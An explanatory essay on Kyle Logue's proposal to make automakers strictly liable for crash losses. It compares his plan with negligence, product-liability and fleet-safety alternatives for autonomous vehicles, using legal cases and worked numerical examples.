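# Kyle Logue's automaker liability proposal and the debate over strict liability and negligence for autonomous vehicles

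## Current crash liability and what Logue would put in its place

Kyle Logue's automaker liability proposal would make carmakers pay for the losses from crashes involving their vehicles, whether or not anyone was at fault and whether a person or a computer was driving. Logue is a law professor at the University of Michigan. His main fields are torts (civil wrongs, such as careless driving, for which the injured person can sue), tax and insurance, according to the Federalist Society's *Kyle Logue* page. He published the plan in *Should Automakers Be Responsible for Accidents?* (2019), an article in *Regulation*, a magazine of the Cato Institute, a Washington think tank. In March 2026 he extended the argument to physical harm from AI systems generally.

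Most US crash claims depend on proving that a driver was careless, but an autonomous vehicle has no driver to accuse. Its computer does all the driving while engaged, with no human supervising, so driver-assistance systems that need supervision do not count. Under negligence, a person or company pays only for failing to take reasonable care, while strict liability requires no proof of carelessness. Logue wants enterprise liability, a form of strict liability in which a business pays for the injuries its product or activity causes, even if no one proves a defect. Other law professors, among them Mark Geistfeld, David Vladeck, Bryant Walker Smith, and Kenneth Abraham writing with Robert Rabin, have proposed different liability rules.

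### How a crash victim recovers today

In most states, a person injured in a crash sues the other driver for negligence. She must prove that the driver failed to act as a reasonable driver would and that this failure injured her. The driver's liability insurance, which covers what the policyholder owes to others, then pays up to its limit. She and her first-party insurance, which covers her own losses and includes health and disability insurance, bear whatever she cannot recover from a driver at fault.

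Crane, Logue and Pilz explain in *A Survey of Legal Issues* (2017) that in a no-fault state, each driver's own auto policy pays first and tort suits have only a limited role. PropertyCasualty360 (2025) listed twelve such states, including Michigan, New York and Florida, plus Puerto Rico. The compulsory coverage can be low, as in Florida, where the minimum for personal injury is $10,000.

A victim can also sue the carmaker under product liability law. US courts have spoken of "strict liability" for sellers of defective products since the 1963 California case *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products*, but the term is misleading in cases about a car's design. The victim must prove a design defect, and most courts look for one by asking whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risk. In effect, they weigh the cost of a safer design against the harm it would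 prevent, which is close to the test for negligence. Crane and colleagues observe that plaintiffs who lose on product liability typically lose on negligence as well. Logue therefore describes existing carmaker liability as mostly a negligence regime.

Carmakers pay for few crashes. Crane and colleagues cite a common statistic that driver error accounts for 90 percent of crashes and a defective vehicle alone for 2 percent. When a carmaker does pay, it recovers most of the money by raising car prices, either to cover the payment directly or to cover its insurance premiums. Auto insurance does not cover some of the losses, because most states do not require drivers to insure against their own losses and the minimum liability coverage they must carry is often smaller than the loss.

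### Care, activity and residual risk

Logue's case against this system relies on a distinction between care level and activity level, which comes from the economics of accident law. The care level is how much a carmaker or driver does to make each car or trip safer. The activity level is how many cars the maker sells, or how many miles people drive, however carefully.

Suppose an automaker sells *n* cars and spends *x* on safety for each, and each car then carries an expected crash loss of *L(x)*, which falls as *x* rises. The total cost of crashes and of preventing them is *n* × [*x* + *L(x)*]. The best care level, *x\**, is the point at which one more dollar spent on safety reduces expected loss by exactly one dollar. The expected loss that remains at that point, *L(x\*)*, is the cost of the residual risk, which is the crash risk that remains after the automaker has taken every safety measure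 worth its cost.

If courts apply a negligence rule accurately, the maker spends *x\** on care and doesn't pay for the crashes that still happen, so the car's price includes *x\** but nothing for the residual risk. Under enterprise liability, the maker pays *x* + *L(x)*, its spending on care plus the expected crash losses. It chooses the same level of care, but the price now includes both amounts, so fewer people buy the car.

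### The terms of the 2019 proposal

Logue would replace negligence suits against drivers, product liability suits against carmakers and state no-fault schemes with a single claim against the manufacturer. The victim would have to prove only that the harm "arose out of the use of" a vehicle the manufacturer designed and built. It would not matter whether the manufacturer was careless or whether the car or its warnings were defective.

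The scheme would cover every automobile sold after the statute takes effect, whether driven by a human, a computer or both. Logue leaves open what happens to older cars and how long a maker stays responsible for a car it has sold. He mentions the vehicle's useful life and a fixed term of perhaps ten years as possible periods of responsibility.

Recovery would "probably" be limited to economic loss, meaning medical bills, lost income and property damage. Logue's reasons are that people rarely buy insurance against pain and suffering, which could mean that they do not want to pay for such cover in the price of a car, and that leaving it out is a common political compromise in schemes that replace lawsuits. But the Cato Institute article itself cites estimates that non-economic harm from crashes is more than twice the economic harm, which would leave carmakers bearing less than a third of the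 total. Although Logue says carmakers would charge enough to "fully internalize" the costs of crashes, under this limit they would internalize only the economic part. His earlier work gives a reason to include non-economic loss. Hanson and Logue (1990) held in *The First-Party Insurance Externality* that paying for it has doubtful value as insurance but clear value as deterrence.

Other firms that design, build, sell or distribute the vehicle could be liable too, and Logue expects them to divide the cost among themselves by contract. He writes that courts should enforce those contracts unless they shift the cost to a firm that cannot pay. Who ends up paying would depend on bargaining power. Carmakers have long dictated terms to their parts suppliers, but Crane and colleagues report earlier research showing that software suppliers did better at capping their liability. A carmaker might therefore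 bear much of the cost of a crash caused by a supplier's software.

Logue calls his proposal a rough outline for discussion and says its design would need empirical research, including on whether the deterrence gains predicted in theory would occur in practice.

### Why Logue expects fewer crashes

Deterrence here means preventing accidents whose expected cost exceeds the cost of preventing them, the only accidents Hanson and Logue count as preventable. Logue concedes that negligence could achieve this in theory, but he doubts that nearly any of the necessary conditions hold. If courts weighed costs and benefits accurately and automakers responded rationally, each automaker would adopt every worthwhile safety measure to escape liability, and drivers, who would bear the remaining losses, would drive carefully to avoid them.

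Logue first argues that judges and juries may set the standard for a design too high or too low, because judging something like a braking system takes a great deal of technical information. Makers who expect too demanding a standard will add features that impress a jury but prevent few crashes. If courts rely on industry custom instead, a maker can avoid liability by matching its competitors, even if the whole industry lags on safety. Under enterprise liability, the maker pays for the crash whether or not a court would have faulted the design, so the maker itself weighs the cost of a safety feature against the crashes it would prevent. It would also save nothing by adding warnings that only annoy drivers, since they would no longer protect it in court. This argument seems right, but Logue doesn't estimate how often courts err or in which direction.

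Drivers are even less likely to respond to liability as the theory requires. They would have to know the law, know how much each habit adds to the risk, bear the cost themselves and reason about it without bias. Few people could say how much texting or an abrupt lane change raises the chance of a crash, and Logue thinks most underestimate it.

The car's price also leaves out the residual risk, even when courts make no mistakes. Without insurance, this would matter little for the buyer's own losses, because a buyer who expected to pay for her own injuries would consider that cost before buying, even if the price did not include it. Insurance keeps buyers from taking that cost into account, an idea Logue draws from work he and Jon Hanson published in 1990.

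Hanson and Logue started from Guido Calabresi, the legal scholar who first argued that accident law should minimize the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them. Calabresi had warned that insurance weakens deterrence when insurers lump together people with different risks. Hanson and Logue applied this warning to first-party insurance and found that health and life insurers rarely adjusted premiums for what a customer bought, how much of it she bought or how carefully she used it. Insurers did not charge more for a hard, slippery bathtub or less for a clothes iron that shuts itself off, and those that asked about smoking did not ask which brand or how many. A customer who picks a riskier product therefore passes most of the expected cost to everyone else in the insurance pool. Hanson and Logue called this the first-party insurance externality. Their evidence is old, and they gathered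 it informally by reading policies and telephoning people in the industry.

The 1990 theory made a possible exception for car insurance. Hanson and Logue thought that car insurance, unlike other first-party insurance, might sort people by risk reasonably well, and they suspected that other scholars had missed the externality because they kept using car insurance as their example. The theory therefore needs a further argument to apply to cars. Logue's 2019 argument is that auto policies cover only a fraction of crash losses, in many cases a small one. Much of the rest falls on taxpayers and on health and disability insurers, who charge careful and reckless drivers the same. How much this matters depends on the size of that share, and the Cato Institute article gives no figure for it.

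Drivers may grow careless if the carmaker always pays. Hanson and Logue answered a general version of this worry in 1990. In their example, a consumer faces an expected accident cost of $10,000, thinks she has an 80 percent chance of winning her claim and expects to spend $3,000 on litigation. She expects to recover ($10,000 − $3,000) × 0.80 = $5,600, so she still has $4,400 of her own at stake, besides pain that money does not repair. But this argument depends on lawsuits being expensive and uncertain. A victim who has to prove only that the harm arose from using the car would face less expense and uncertainty, and so would have less at stake.

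### Handing the cost to auto insurers

To change driver behavior, the 2019 proposal relies on auto insurers. Logue expects carmakers, once liable, to pass much of the expected cost of crashes to these insurers by contract. He admits that this looks odd, since the scheme is meant to make carmakers pay, but he argues that insurers are better placed to influence drivers. They hold decades of claims data, and telematics (sensors and software that report how a car moves) lets them base premiums on braking, speeding, cornering and miles traveled. They now have little reason to use these tools fully because they cover so little of the loss. If they covered more, competition for customers would push them to reward people for driving more safely and driving less.

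Logue describes several ways the market might arrange this. A carmaker could team up with an insurer and sell the car and the insurance together. It could lease cars instead of selling them, under terms that let it take the car back from a driver who stops paying premiums or becomes uninsurable. Or it could favor commercial fleets that can afford proper insurance.

Logue's proposal depends on these contracts more than his phrasing suggests. If the maker simply adds the average expected loss to the sale price, the buyer pays it once, however she drives and however far. That may discourage her from buying a car, but it gives her no reason to slow down. Only a premium that continues after the sale and varies with her driving can do that, so the benefit for drivers depends on an insurance market that the statute would not create. Logue also grants that auto insurers are worse than health insurers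 at controlling medical spending, which is a drawback of moving medical costs to them. People might also pay twice for the same medical cover, a question that belongs with the scheme's effects on prices.

### An invented example

Suppose a hypothetical car has an expected crash loss of $500 over its life, all of it economic. The maker can add two safety parts, which cost $100 each and work independently of each other. The first prevents $150 of expected loss and the second prevents $60, so only the first is worth its cost.

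| Liability rule | Parts fitted | Maker spends on parts | Maker pays for crashes | Victims and their insurers bear | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence, accurate courts | First only | $100 | $0 | $350 | $450 |
| Negligence, standard too low | Neither | $0 | $0 | $500 | $500 |
| Negligence, standard too high | Both | $200 | $0 | $290 | $490 |
| Enterprise liability | First only | $100 | $350 | $0 | $450 |

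With accurate courts, the maker fits the first part because leaving it out would be negligent and would cost at least $150 in damages. It skips the second without penalty. A court that follows a lagging industry custom lets the maker skip both, and society loses $50 compared with the best outcome. An over-strict court wastes $40 by leading the maker to fit the second part, but only if leaving it out exposes the maker to the whole remaining $350. That can happen when nobody can tell which crashes the part would have stopped. If the court charged the maker just for the $60 of harm that the part would have prevented, the maker would pay the $60 rather than buy the part.

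Enterprise liability leads the maker to build the same car as an accurately applied negligence rule would, without a court having to assess either part. Victims, their health insurers and taxpayers bear the remaining $350 under negligence, while under enterprise liability the maker pays it and passes on as much of it to buyers as competition allows.

The example assumes that all the loss is economic. If non-economic harm is more than twice as large as economic harm, as estimated, less than $50 of the $150 loss that the first part prevents is economic. A maker liable only for economic loss would leave the part out, because spending $100 on it would save less than $50. Logue does not draw this conclusion, but it follows from his numbers if the part reduces both kinds of harm in proportion. On these figures, a scheme limited to economic loss could make cars less safe than an accurately applied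 negligence rule with full damages would.

### The 2026 version

In 2017 Crane, Logue and Pilz wrote that a scheme like workers' compensation, in which employers pay for workplace injuries regardless of fault, "seems unlikely to be adopted anytime soon". By March 2026 Logue was recommending such a scheme. In *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, he proposes that manufacturers and deployers of AI systems pay for all physical injuries arising out of the use of those systems. His examples are autonomous vehicles, medical AI and robots.

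Logue now says that three conditions must all hold for enterprise liability. First, the AI enterprise must be the "cheapest deterrable cost avoider", the party that can reduce the harm at least cost and will respond to liability. Second, consumers must be impossible to deter, because they have cognitive biases and their health and disability insurers do not set premiums according to their exposure to AI products. Third, the residual risk must be idiosyncratic and insurable, so that injuries are scattered enough for an insurer to spread the losses and the enterprise can reasonably include the cost of coverage in its price.

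For ordinary crashes, the third condition looks easy to meet. Crane and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that private insurers already handle workers' compensation, where payouts are much larger than any the researchers could conceive of for autonomous vehicles. They were less sure about vehicles traveling in tightly linked columns, which could crash many at a time and might be hard for insurers to price at first. They were also less sure about crashes caused deliberately by hackers, which they thought were perhaps the hardest risk of all to price. A single attack on a whole fleet would be neither idiosyncratic nor easy to spread, so it would be the weakest candidate for enterprise liability under Logue's test.

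In 2019 Logue left the institutional design open. The later paper sketches a federal statute that bars state tort suits over the harms it covers and has an administrative body decide claims. Claimants receive set benefits from a schedule instead of a jury's award. The schedule includes non-pecuniary harm, which the 2019 proposal would probably have limited. Including it partly restores the incentive to fit the $100 part, to a degree that depends on how generous the schedule is. The scope has also changed. The statute is for AI systems, so it would seem to exclude an ordinary car with a person at the wheel, although Logue says that his three conditions apply to any product or service that causes physical harm.

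Logue would not extend enterprise liability to financial and legal AI. An AI adviser may well be the party that can prevent careless advice or a botched trade at the lowest cost, but Logue would handle those failures under existing law: a heightened duty of care, duties of loyalty, and strict liability for errors in carrying out an instruction. Even with good financial advice, clients still face market risk, which no insurer can spread because it hits all of them at once. Enterprise liability would make the adviser guarantee results it cannot control.

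Part of Logue's proposal could proceed without Congress. He argues that common-law courts could use the three conditions to move toward enterprise liability case by case, and refuse it where the conditions fail.

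## What an injured person would have to prove under each proposal

Suppose an autonomous car hits a pedestrian crossing a street. Its sensors, brakes and software work as the maker designed them, and the fleet running that software crashes half as often per mile as human drivers do. Under Logue's proposal, the pedestrian would have to prove only that her injuries arose out of the use of the car, which nobody would dispute. Under existing law or the rules Geistfeld and Vladeck propose, she would have to prove more and would probably lose.

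### Her claim under existing law

The injured person has no careless driver to sue, so she must prove a defect in the car. David Vladeck, a law professor at Georgetown University, considered a very similar accident in *Machines Without Principals* (2014), using the facts of *Arnold v. Reuther*, a 1957 Louisiana case. Mrs. Arnold hurried into a New Orleans street without looking, and a turning car hit her. She admitted her own carelessness but argued that the driver had the last clear chance to avoid her. She lost because the court thought no human being could have reacted in time. Vladeck replaced the driver with a computer and asked whether Mrs. Arnold would now win.

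Vladeck's answer depends on what other autonomous cars can do. In one version, the car's sensors can detect the injured person at 15 feet, and the industry standard calls for a car to avoid anything it detects at 12. The car should have avoided her, so she would probably win. In the second version, the car detects her at 12 feet and the industry standard is 15. Perhaps no autonomous car on the market could have avoided her, so her chances would be poor.

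The case of the pedestrian hit by a car that worked as designed is closer to the second version. In most states she would have to show that a design able to stop in 12 feet would prevent enough harm to justify its cost. She would need an engineer to testify that such a design is feasible, and probably an economist to testify that it is worth the money. The maker would bring its own experts. In some states the test is instead whether the car was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. Vladeck thinks this test could help or hurt her. Jurors who have heard that autonomous cars will end accidents may expect one to stop for anybody, but they may also doubt that any car can stop for a person who darts in front of it.

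A maker could still lose the case even if its fleet crashed less often than human drivers. Vladeck expects courts to compare an autonomous car with other autonomous cars and with its maker's own specifications, rather than with a reasonable human driver. A fleet that crashes half as often as human drivers would compare poorly with rival fleets that crash a quarter as often as human drivers.

An injured person could prove her case more easily if she could point to a design choice that other makers had avoided. *Operational Agency* (2026) applies the alternative-design test to a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors company, which tried to pull over after a collision instead of stopping where it was. Waymo and Mobileye had publicly documented that their vehicles make a safe stop after a collision, so a plaintiff could show that a safer design was feasible. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles because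 of the maneuver.

Logue would drop the question of defect because he thinks judges and juries answer it badly. The second version of Mrs. Arnold's case makes his doubt plausible, since the verdict could depend on which expert the jury believes about three feet of stopping distance. But under his 2019 plan, a victim with a good case would probably give up damages for non-economic loss. If those damages were twice her economic loss, a successful lawsuit would award three times what the plan would pay. Before legal costs, she would expect more from suing if her chance of winning were above one in three. If legal costs took a third of the award, her chance would have to be better than even. Mrs. Arnold might therefore prefer existing law in the first version of her case and Logue's plan in the second. The benefit schedule in the 2026 version of his plan would narrow the gap between what the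 plan pays and full damages.

### Arguments for keeping existing law

Bryant Walker Smith, who teaches law and engineering at the University of South Carolina, sees no urgent need to replace existing law. In *Automated Driving and Product Liability* (2017), he concluded that current product liability is imperfect but "probably compatible" with automated driving. He expects a larger share of crashes to lead to product claims as computers take over from drivers, but he also expects far fewer crashes, so the industry will bear "a bigger slice of a smaller pie." Brookings' *Products Liability and Driverless Cars* similarly concludes that existing tort and contract law can handle nearly all the questions, and that broad new liability statutes would only encumber it.

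Smith judges liability law by whether it compensates victims and makes products safer. He adds that moving from driver negligence to product liability helps compensate victims only if it lets them recover more of their losses. The pedestrian might not recover more. A carmaker can pay a large judgment and many drivers cannot, but she would have to prove a defect to collect from the carmaker.

Requiring proof of a defect could leave more people uncompensated even if autonomous vehicles injure fewer people. Suppose human drivers would have injured 100 pedestrians on certain streets, and 60 of the victims could have proved that the driver was careless. The other 40 would have recovered nothing. An autonomous fleet on the same streets injures only 50, but if every car worked as designed and no jury finds a defect, all 50 bear their own losses. With a fleet twice as safe as human drivers, the number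 of uncompensated victims rises whenever more than half could have recovered from a driver.

Bryan Casey, then a lecturer at Stanford Law School, defends negligence more directly. In *Robot Ipsa Loquitur* (2019), he argues that a court can find negligence without identifying the faulty line of code, though many scholars had assumed that no court could find fault among millions of lines. Under an old doctrine called *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), a jury may infer negligence from the circumstances of an accident, and autonomous cars record those circumstances in great detail.

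Casey's case study is a San Francisco crash from December 2017. A Cruise car in autonomous mode began to change lanes at 12 miles per hour, returned to its original lane and clipped a motorcyclist, Oscar Nilsson, who had moved into the gap. The police blamed Nilsson for passing when it was unsafe. He sued General Motors, alleging that the car itself had driven negligently. Casey thinks that data logs let courts resolve disputes like this one without new law. Like Logue, he regards "strict" liability for a product's design as negligence under another name, and he calls it a "zombie regime," but Logue concludes that liability should no longer depend on fault.

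Casey's argument is a good answer to Logue when the parties disagree about what happened. A jury can judge a computer's bad lane change much as it would judge a person's. Logs help less when everyone knows what happened and the dispute is about how good the car should have been. If the log in the pedestrian's case showed that the car detected her at 12 feet and braked at once, it would be strong evidence that nobody was at fault, and she would lose her case sooner.

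Law professors Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey made a broader version of this defense in *Untangling AI Liability* in February 2026. The "black box" problem is that nobody can see how an AI system reached a particular result. They argue that many tort standards are objective, so a court can decide whether the defendant's conduct or the product's design was reasonable without knowing what went on inside the software. Self-driving cars are one of their examples.

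Abraham and Sharkey would use negligence, product liability, strict liability or a scheme created by a legislature, depending on the setting. They think it would usually be unworkable to treat every AI system as a product, to treat every one as a service, or to give all of them immunity. Logue's 2026 article also treats physical injuries and financial advice differently.

Their argument shows that courts can decide these cases, but not that they would do so accurately and at a reasonable cost, which is Logue's concern. Abraham himself, writing with Robert Rabin in Bloomberg Law's *Driverless Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents*, described design-defect litigation over highly automated vehicles as needlessly expensive and anachronistic. Abraham and Rabin propose a strict liability scheme of their own.

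### Vladeck's rule for failures nobody can explain

Vladeck would keep ordinary product liability when someone can trace a failure to people such as the car's designers, programmers or manufacturers. He would add strict liability only for failures that nobody can trace.

He illustrates this with Mrs. Arnold again. This time the programmers have instructed the car to avoid hitting a person at all costs. It could brake hard or swerve into a brick wall, which it is sturdy enough to hit without unreasonable risk to its occupants. Instead, it brakes gently and hits her, contrary to its instructions. Every part worked, so she can't show a manufacturing defect. A design claim would probably fail too, since jurors might find it sensible that the car slowed down while protecting its occupants.

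Courts can sometimes infer that a car was defective even when the plaintiff cannot identify the defect. Vladeck's example is the litigation over Toyota cars that accelerated suddenly, in which an Oklahoma jury awarded $3 million although the plaintiffs could not isolate the cause. Toyota then moved to settle some 400 other injury cases. But Toyota had received around 60,000 complaints with a common pattern. Courts can draw the inference only for the kind of failure that ordinarily comes from a defect, and a single unexplained crash would probably not qualify. Vladeck grants that such crashes may never happen.

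He gives four reasons for strict liability in these cases:

- People injured through no fault of their own should receive compensation, even if nobody can explain the failure.
- The companies that created the car can absorb the loss or spread it through prices, and the victim cannot.
- Everyone avoids the very high cost of litigating fault that nobody can establish.
- A predictable rule may encourage innovation better than an uncertain search for fault.

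He doesn't argue that autonomous cars are unusually dangerous, because he expects them to be much safer than the cars they replace.

Under ordinary rules the carmaker would probably pay the whole judgment. It could not recover from the supplier of a sensor or a program without evidence that the supplier's part was defective, and in these cases there is none. Vladeck would therefore adapt "common enterprise" liability, which the Federal Trade Commission uses against groups of related companies that take part in a fraud. The firms that designed, programmed and built the car would be jointly liable because they worked toward a common end, even if they were otherwise unrelated and none had done anything wrong. Vladeck's proposal is narrower than Logue's similarly named enterprise liability, which would apply whether or not anyone could explain the crash.

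Vladeck says his proposal is not a no-fault system, which he defines as one that substitutes mandatory insurance for access to the courts. Under his proposal, courts would create and apply the rule. The statute Logue proposed in 2026 would be a no-fault system by that definition, or close to one, because it would replace state tort suits with administrative claims.

Vladeck's rule would not help the pedestrian, because the car that hit her did what its designers intended. The explanation for the crash may simply be that the stopping distance was too long. She would be better off if the engineers could not explain it. Yet Vladeck's reasons for strict liability apply to her too: she may have done nothing wrong, the maker can spread her loss just as easily, and a trial about alternative designs would be expensive. His reasons therefore seem to support a wider rule than the one he proposes, and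 a wider rule would look a lot like Logue's. The narrow rule would also create a new dispute. A maker could escape strict liability by offering an explanation that involves no defect, and the parties would then need experts to argue about whether it was right, which would bring back the expense Vladeck wants to avoid.

Families for Safe Streets, an advocacy group, has a plan without this boundary. According to Streetsblog SF's *Driverless Cars Could Save Tens of Thousands of Lives* (2026), the group wants victims to receive automatic compensation up to a set amount, without proving fault, from a fund that the whole autonomous vehicle industry pays into. The pedestrian would recover her losses up to that amount as easily as under Logue's plan. She could claim more, but the companies could contest the excess. Logue would charge each maker for its own crashes, while the fund would charge companies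 according to market share, so a maker with safe cars would pay as much as an equally large maker with dangerous ones unless the later division of costs among the responsible firms corrected this.

### Geistfeld's fleet-safety test

In 2017, Mark Geistfeld of New York University proposed a more direct remedy for court error. All the autonomous cars in a fleet run the same operating system, so he treats that system as a single driver operating many cars at once. If a fully functioning autonomous car hits someone, Geistfeld would have the court look at how the whole fleet performs instead of examining what the car did in that crash, as it would with a human driver.

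He argues that this gives a clear answer under rules most states already follow. A maker meets its duty to design a reasonably safe operating system if aggregate premarket test data show that the fleet is at least twice as safe as conventional vehicles. It must also warn buyers that even a properly working car will sometimes crash, which it can do by disclosing the annual risk-adjusted premium for insuring the car. Insurers can calculate that premium from the same fleet data. A maker that does both owes nothing for a crash caused by a fully functioning car. If premarket tests showed the same safety record, the pedestrian's design claim fails. Any claim about warnings also fails, even though the maker warned the buyer and not her.

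Makers would remain liable in several situations:

- Malfunctioning hardware or a programming error causes the crash (strict liability).
- A hacker causes the operating system to malfunction (strict liability, with what Geistfeld calls "an important caveat").
- The maker fails to adopt a reasonably safe design or to give adequate warnings about deploying the car safely (ordinary product liability).
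- The maker fails to treat buyers and bystanders equally when it designs the car and its software (ordinary negligence).
- The maker violates the federal safety rules that Geistfeld proposes (automatic negligence).

The pedestrian's strongest claim is probably the one about unequal treatment. She would have to show, for example, that the software put her at greater risk to spare the occupants a hard stop.

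Geistfeld wants the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal auto safety regulator, to write the testing and disclosure duties into federal rules. According to *Where Tech Meets Tort* (Pankey 2023), Geistfeld would not leave the details to judges because makers cannot tell from tort law how many miles they must test, on which roads or in what conditions, and NHTSA has the expertise to decide. He would also require makers to update the software after sale when safety problems appear. Compliance with the federal rules would satisfy a maker's tort duties on testing and disclosure in most states and would block conflicting claims in the rest. Pankey supports the plan but doubts that NHTSA will adopt anything so sweeping soon.

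If the test works, Logue's complaint about courts is much weaker, because a jury would no longer have to evaluate a braking system. The test still leaves room for error, since somebody has to decide which human drivers to use for comparison and whether to count crashes, injuries or deaths. An average can also hide a particular flaw. A fleet could be twice as safe as human drivers overall and still handle crosswalks badly, or pull over after a collision when it ought to stop. Casey calls a blanket safe harbor for makers that reach a safety threshold "fatally flawed." Geistfeld's protection is narrower, because the liabilities above remain, but it has much the same effect on claims about the design of a working system.

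The fixed threshold can also remove the incentive to make a car safer. The invented car from the earlier example has an expected crash loss of $500 over its life. If a human-driven car has an expected loss of $1,000, the invented car is already twice as safe without either optional part. Geistfeld's test therefore gives the maker no reason to add the first part, even though it costs $100 and prevents $150 of loss. A court makes the same mistake when it sets the standard of care too low.

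The disclosed premium might fix this. If the part cut premiums by the full $150 over the car's life, buyers would pay $100 for it. But as Logue points out, auto insurance covers only some of the losses from crashes. If it covers less than two-thirds of them, the part saves the buyer less than $100 in premiums, and a buyer who considers only price will not want it.

Even if the threshold in Geistfeld's test were perfect and courts never made a mistake, victims and their insurers would still bear the residual risk. If neither the maker nor the owner owes a pedestrian anything, no liability insurer has to pay her, and her losses might not appear in the car's insurance premium at all. Logue's argument about buyers' own injuries depends on the first-party insurance externality, but his argument about pedestrians does not, because a car buyer has no financial reason to consider a stranger's injuries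 unless the law makes the maker or the owner pay for them. His case against Geistfeld's test is therefore strongest for people outside the car.

Geistfeld worries mainly that uncertainty about liability slows the development of a technology that saves lives. Logue's enterprise liability rule would cost makers more than Geistfeld's test, but the cost need not be hard to predict. A maker with enough fleet data to pass the test could use the same data to estimate how many crashes it would have to pay for.

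## Who pays when autonomous and human-driven cars collide

Smith describes a crash at a rural intersection. The driver of car A carelessly runs a stop sign and hits car B, seriously injuring the people inside. If a person was driving car B responsibly, she owes nothing, and her passengers probably wouldn't sue her. If a computer was driving, the passengers may argue that it should have detected that car A wasn't slowing down and taken evasive action. A jury may expect such defensive driving from a computer even though it would never expect it from a person. Smith compares this to the claims carmakers already face when a safety system performs unreasonably in a crash started by a driver's mistake.

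Suppose a passenger in car B suffers a $100,000 injury, all of it economic loss, and driver A has $25,000 of liability insurance and no other assets. If a person was driving car B, driver A owes the whole $100,000, but the passenger collects only $25,000. She and her own insurers bear the other $75,000.

If a computer was driving car B, she can also sue its maker. Say a jury finds the design defective and puts 80 percent of the fault on driver A and 20 percent on the maker. In a state where each defendant owes only its own share, the maker pays $20,000 and the passenger is still $55,000 short. Other states apply joint and several liability, which lets a victim collect the whole judgment from any one defendant. In those states, the maker could end up paying the $75,000 that driver A cannot.

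In the verdicts from 2006 to 2015 that Smith examined, defendants won 53 percent of product liability cases involving motor vehicles and 35 percent of ordinary driver negligence cases. The median award to a winning plaintiff was about $2 million in the product cases and $30,000 in the negligence cases. Smith suggests that the expense of a product case discourages people with less severe injuries from pursuing one, and a $100,000 injury might well be too small to justify that expense.

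Under Logue's 2019 rule, the passenger would recover her $100,000, but who would pay her is less clear. The crash arose out of the use of both cars, so the rule covers both makers, and the Cato Institute article gives no formula for dividing the loss between them. Logue expects the firms that design, build and sell a car, which already do business with each other, to divide its crash costs by contract. The makers of two colliding cars may have no such relationship, although large makers' cars would collide with each other often enough to make a standing agreement worthwhile.

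### Three ways to divide the loss

The table shows what each maker would pay toward the passenger's $100,000 under three possible rules. Under the rule in the last row, the jury's 80/20 split stands and car A's maker pays driver A's share.

| Rule | Car A's maker pays | Car B's maker pays |
|---|---|---|
| Each maker pays for its own occupants | $0 | $100,000 |
| Equal shares | $50,000 | $50,000 |
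| Shares by fault | $80,000 | $20,000 |

If each maker pays for its own occupants, car B's maker has a strong reason to program the car to watch for people who run stop signs. Abraham and Rabin (2019), in *Automated Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents*, make a similar argument about cars that warn each other by radio. If one car's system fails and the other's works, the maker of the working car would still pay for its own occupants under their proposal, so that it looks for ways to avoid crashes caused by other cars' failures.

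But this rule gives car A's maker no reason to protect anyone outside car A. The maker would save nothing by adding automatic braking that spared people in other cars, and it could profit from building heavier cars that protect their occupants while endangering others. The price of car A would also leave out the harm it does to others, which is a large part of what Logue wants the price to include. Pedestrians have no car, so they would need a separate rule.

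Equal shares are cheap to administer, because nobody has to find out how the collision happened. But they can make the maker of the safer car pay for collisions its cars didn't cause. Imagine 10,000 autonomous cars that never cause a collision but are hit 100 times by careless human drivers, with $100,000 of injuries each time. The autonomous cars' maker owes half of the $10 million, or $500 for every car it sold.

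Equal shares also weaken both makers' incentives to invest in safety. Suppose a $60 braking part would prevent $100 of expected loss in collisions with other makers' cars. The part is worth fitting, but a maker that pays half the loss saves only $50 and leaves it out. Charging each maker the full loss would solve this, but together they would pay twice what the victim lost, and someone would have to decide where the extra money goes.

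Dividing the loss by fault seems fairer, since the maker whose customer ran the stop sign pays most of it. But to set the 80/20 split, someone has to decide how early car B's computer should have predicted that car A would not stop, and whether a better design would have predicted it sooner. Logue wants to take such questions about reasonable design away from courts.

Fault can be hard to assign even when the facts are plain. Smith recounts a minor crash in February 2016, when one of Google's research cars pulled back into a travel lane in front of a bus. The software and the test driver both predicted that the bus would yield, so the driver did not intervene. The bus did not yield. Google then changed its software to treat buses and other large vehicles as less likely to give way. It is unclear how much blame the software should bear for a prediction that an attentive person also made.

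The victim would avoid most of this if the makers paid her first and argued afterward, and two large companies with good crash data would probably settle most of their disputes. But the makers would still have a reason to add features that impress whoever assigns fault, which is one of the distortions Logue blames on negligence. Lawyers would also take a share of the money. Abraham and Rabin cite a 1987 study by the research organization RAND, in which legal fees made up 45 cents of every dollar spent on auto injury cases.

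Equal shares fit Logue's text best because they require no finding of fault. But they weaken the incentives that are his main reason for the proposal, so he would have to give something up whichever rule he chose.

### Who was driving, and how old the car is

Logue's 2019 plan would make the automaker pay whether a person or a computer was driving, so a court would not have to decide which. If the plan covered only computer-driven cars, the passenger would have to prove that the computer was in control, and the maker could reply that a person had taken over a second before the impact.

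Lawsuits over driver-assistance systems show how much can depend on that question under current law. *Benavides v. Tesla* arose after George McGee crashed his Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, in 2019. The case concerned Autopilot, which steers and brakes but needs a driver's supervision. As Changing Lanes' *Robotaxi Companies Must Always Pay* recounts, Tesla lost $243 million on August 1, 2025, because the court found Autopilot defective, even though a person was at the wheel. In most states, a jury in such a case can divide fault by percentage between the driver and the maker, so both have good reason to spend heavily on arguing about who should have prevented the crash.

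Smith discusses an earlier crash with more possible causes, in which a truck turned across a divided highway and a Tesla on Autopilot struck its trailer, killing the Tesla's driver. The truck driver may have failed to yield, the Tesla driver failed to brake, and Autopilot and a separate automatic braking system failed to recognize the trailer. Under the 2019 plan, the dead man's family could claim compensation without establishing which of these failures caused the crash. But they would probably recover only economic loss, so an award as large as the one in *Benavides* would be very unlikely.

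Exempting older cars, even temporarily, would bring back some of the work of sorting out who pays. Logue leaves open whether cars sold before the statute takes effect should stay exempt or come under it gradually. Suppose car A is old and exempt. The passenger claims her $100,000 from car B's maker, the only maker the plan covers in this crash. Logue does not settle whether negligence suits would survive for exempt cars. If they do, car B's maker could collect driver A's $25,000 insurance policy by proving that driver A was careless. Otherwise, it must pay for harm caused by drivers whose cars are outside the plan.

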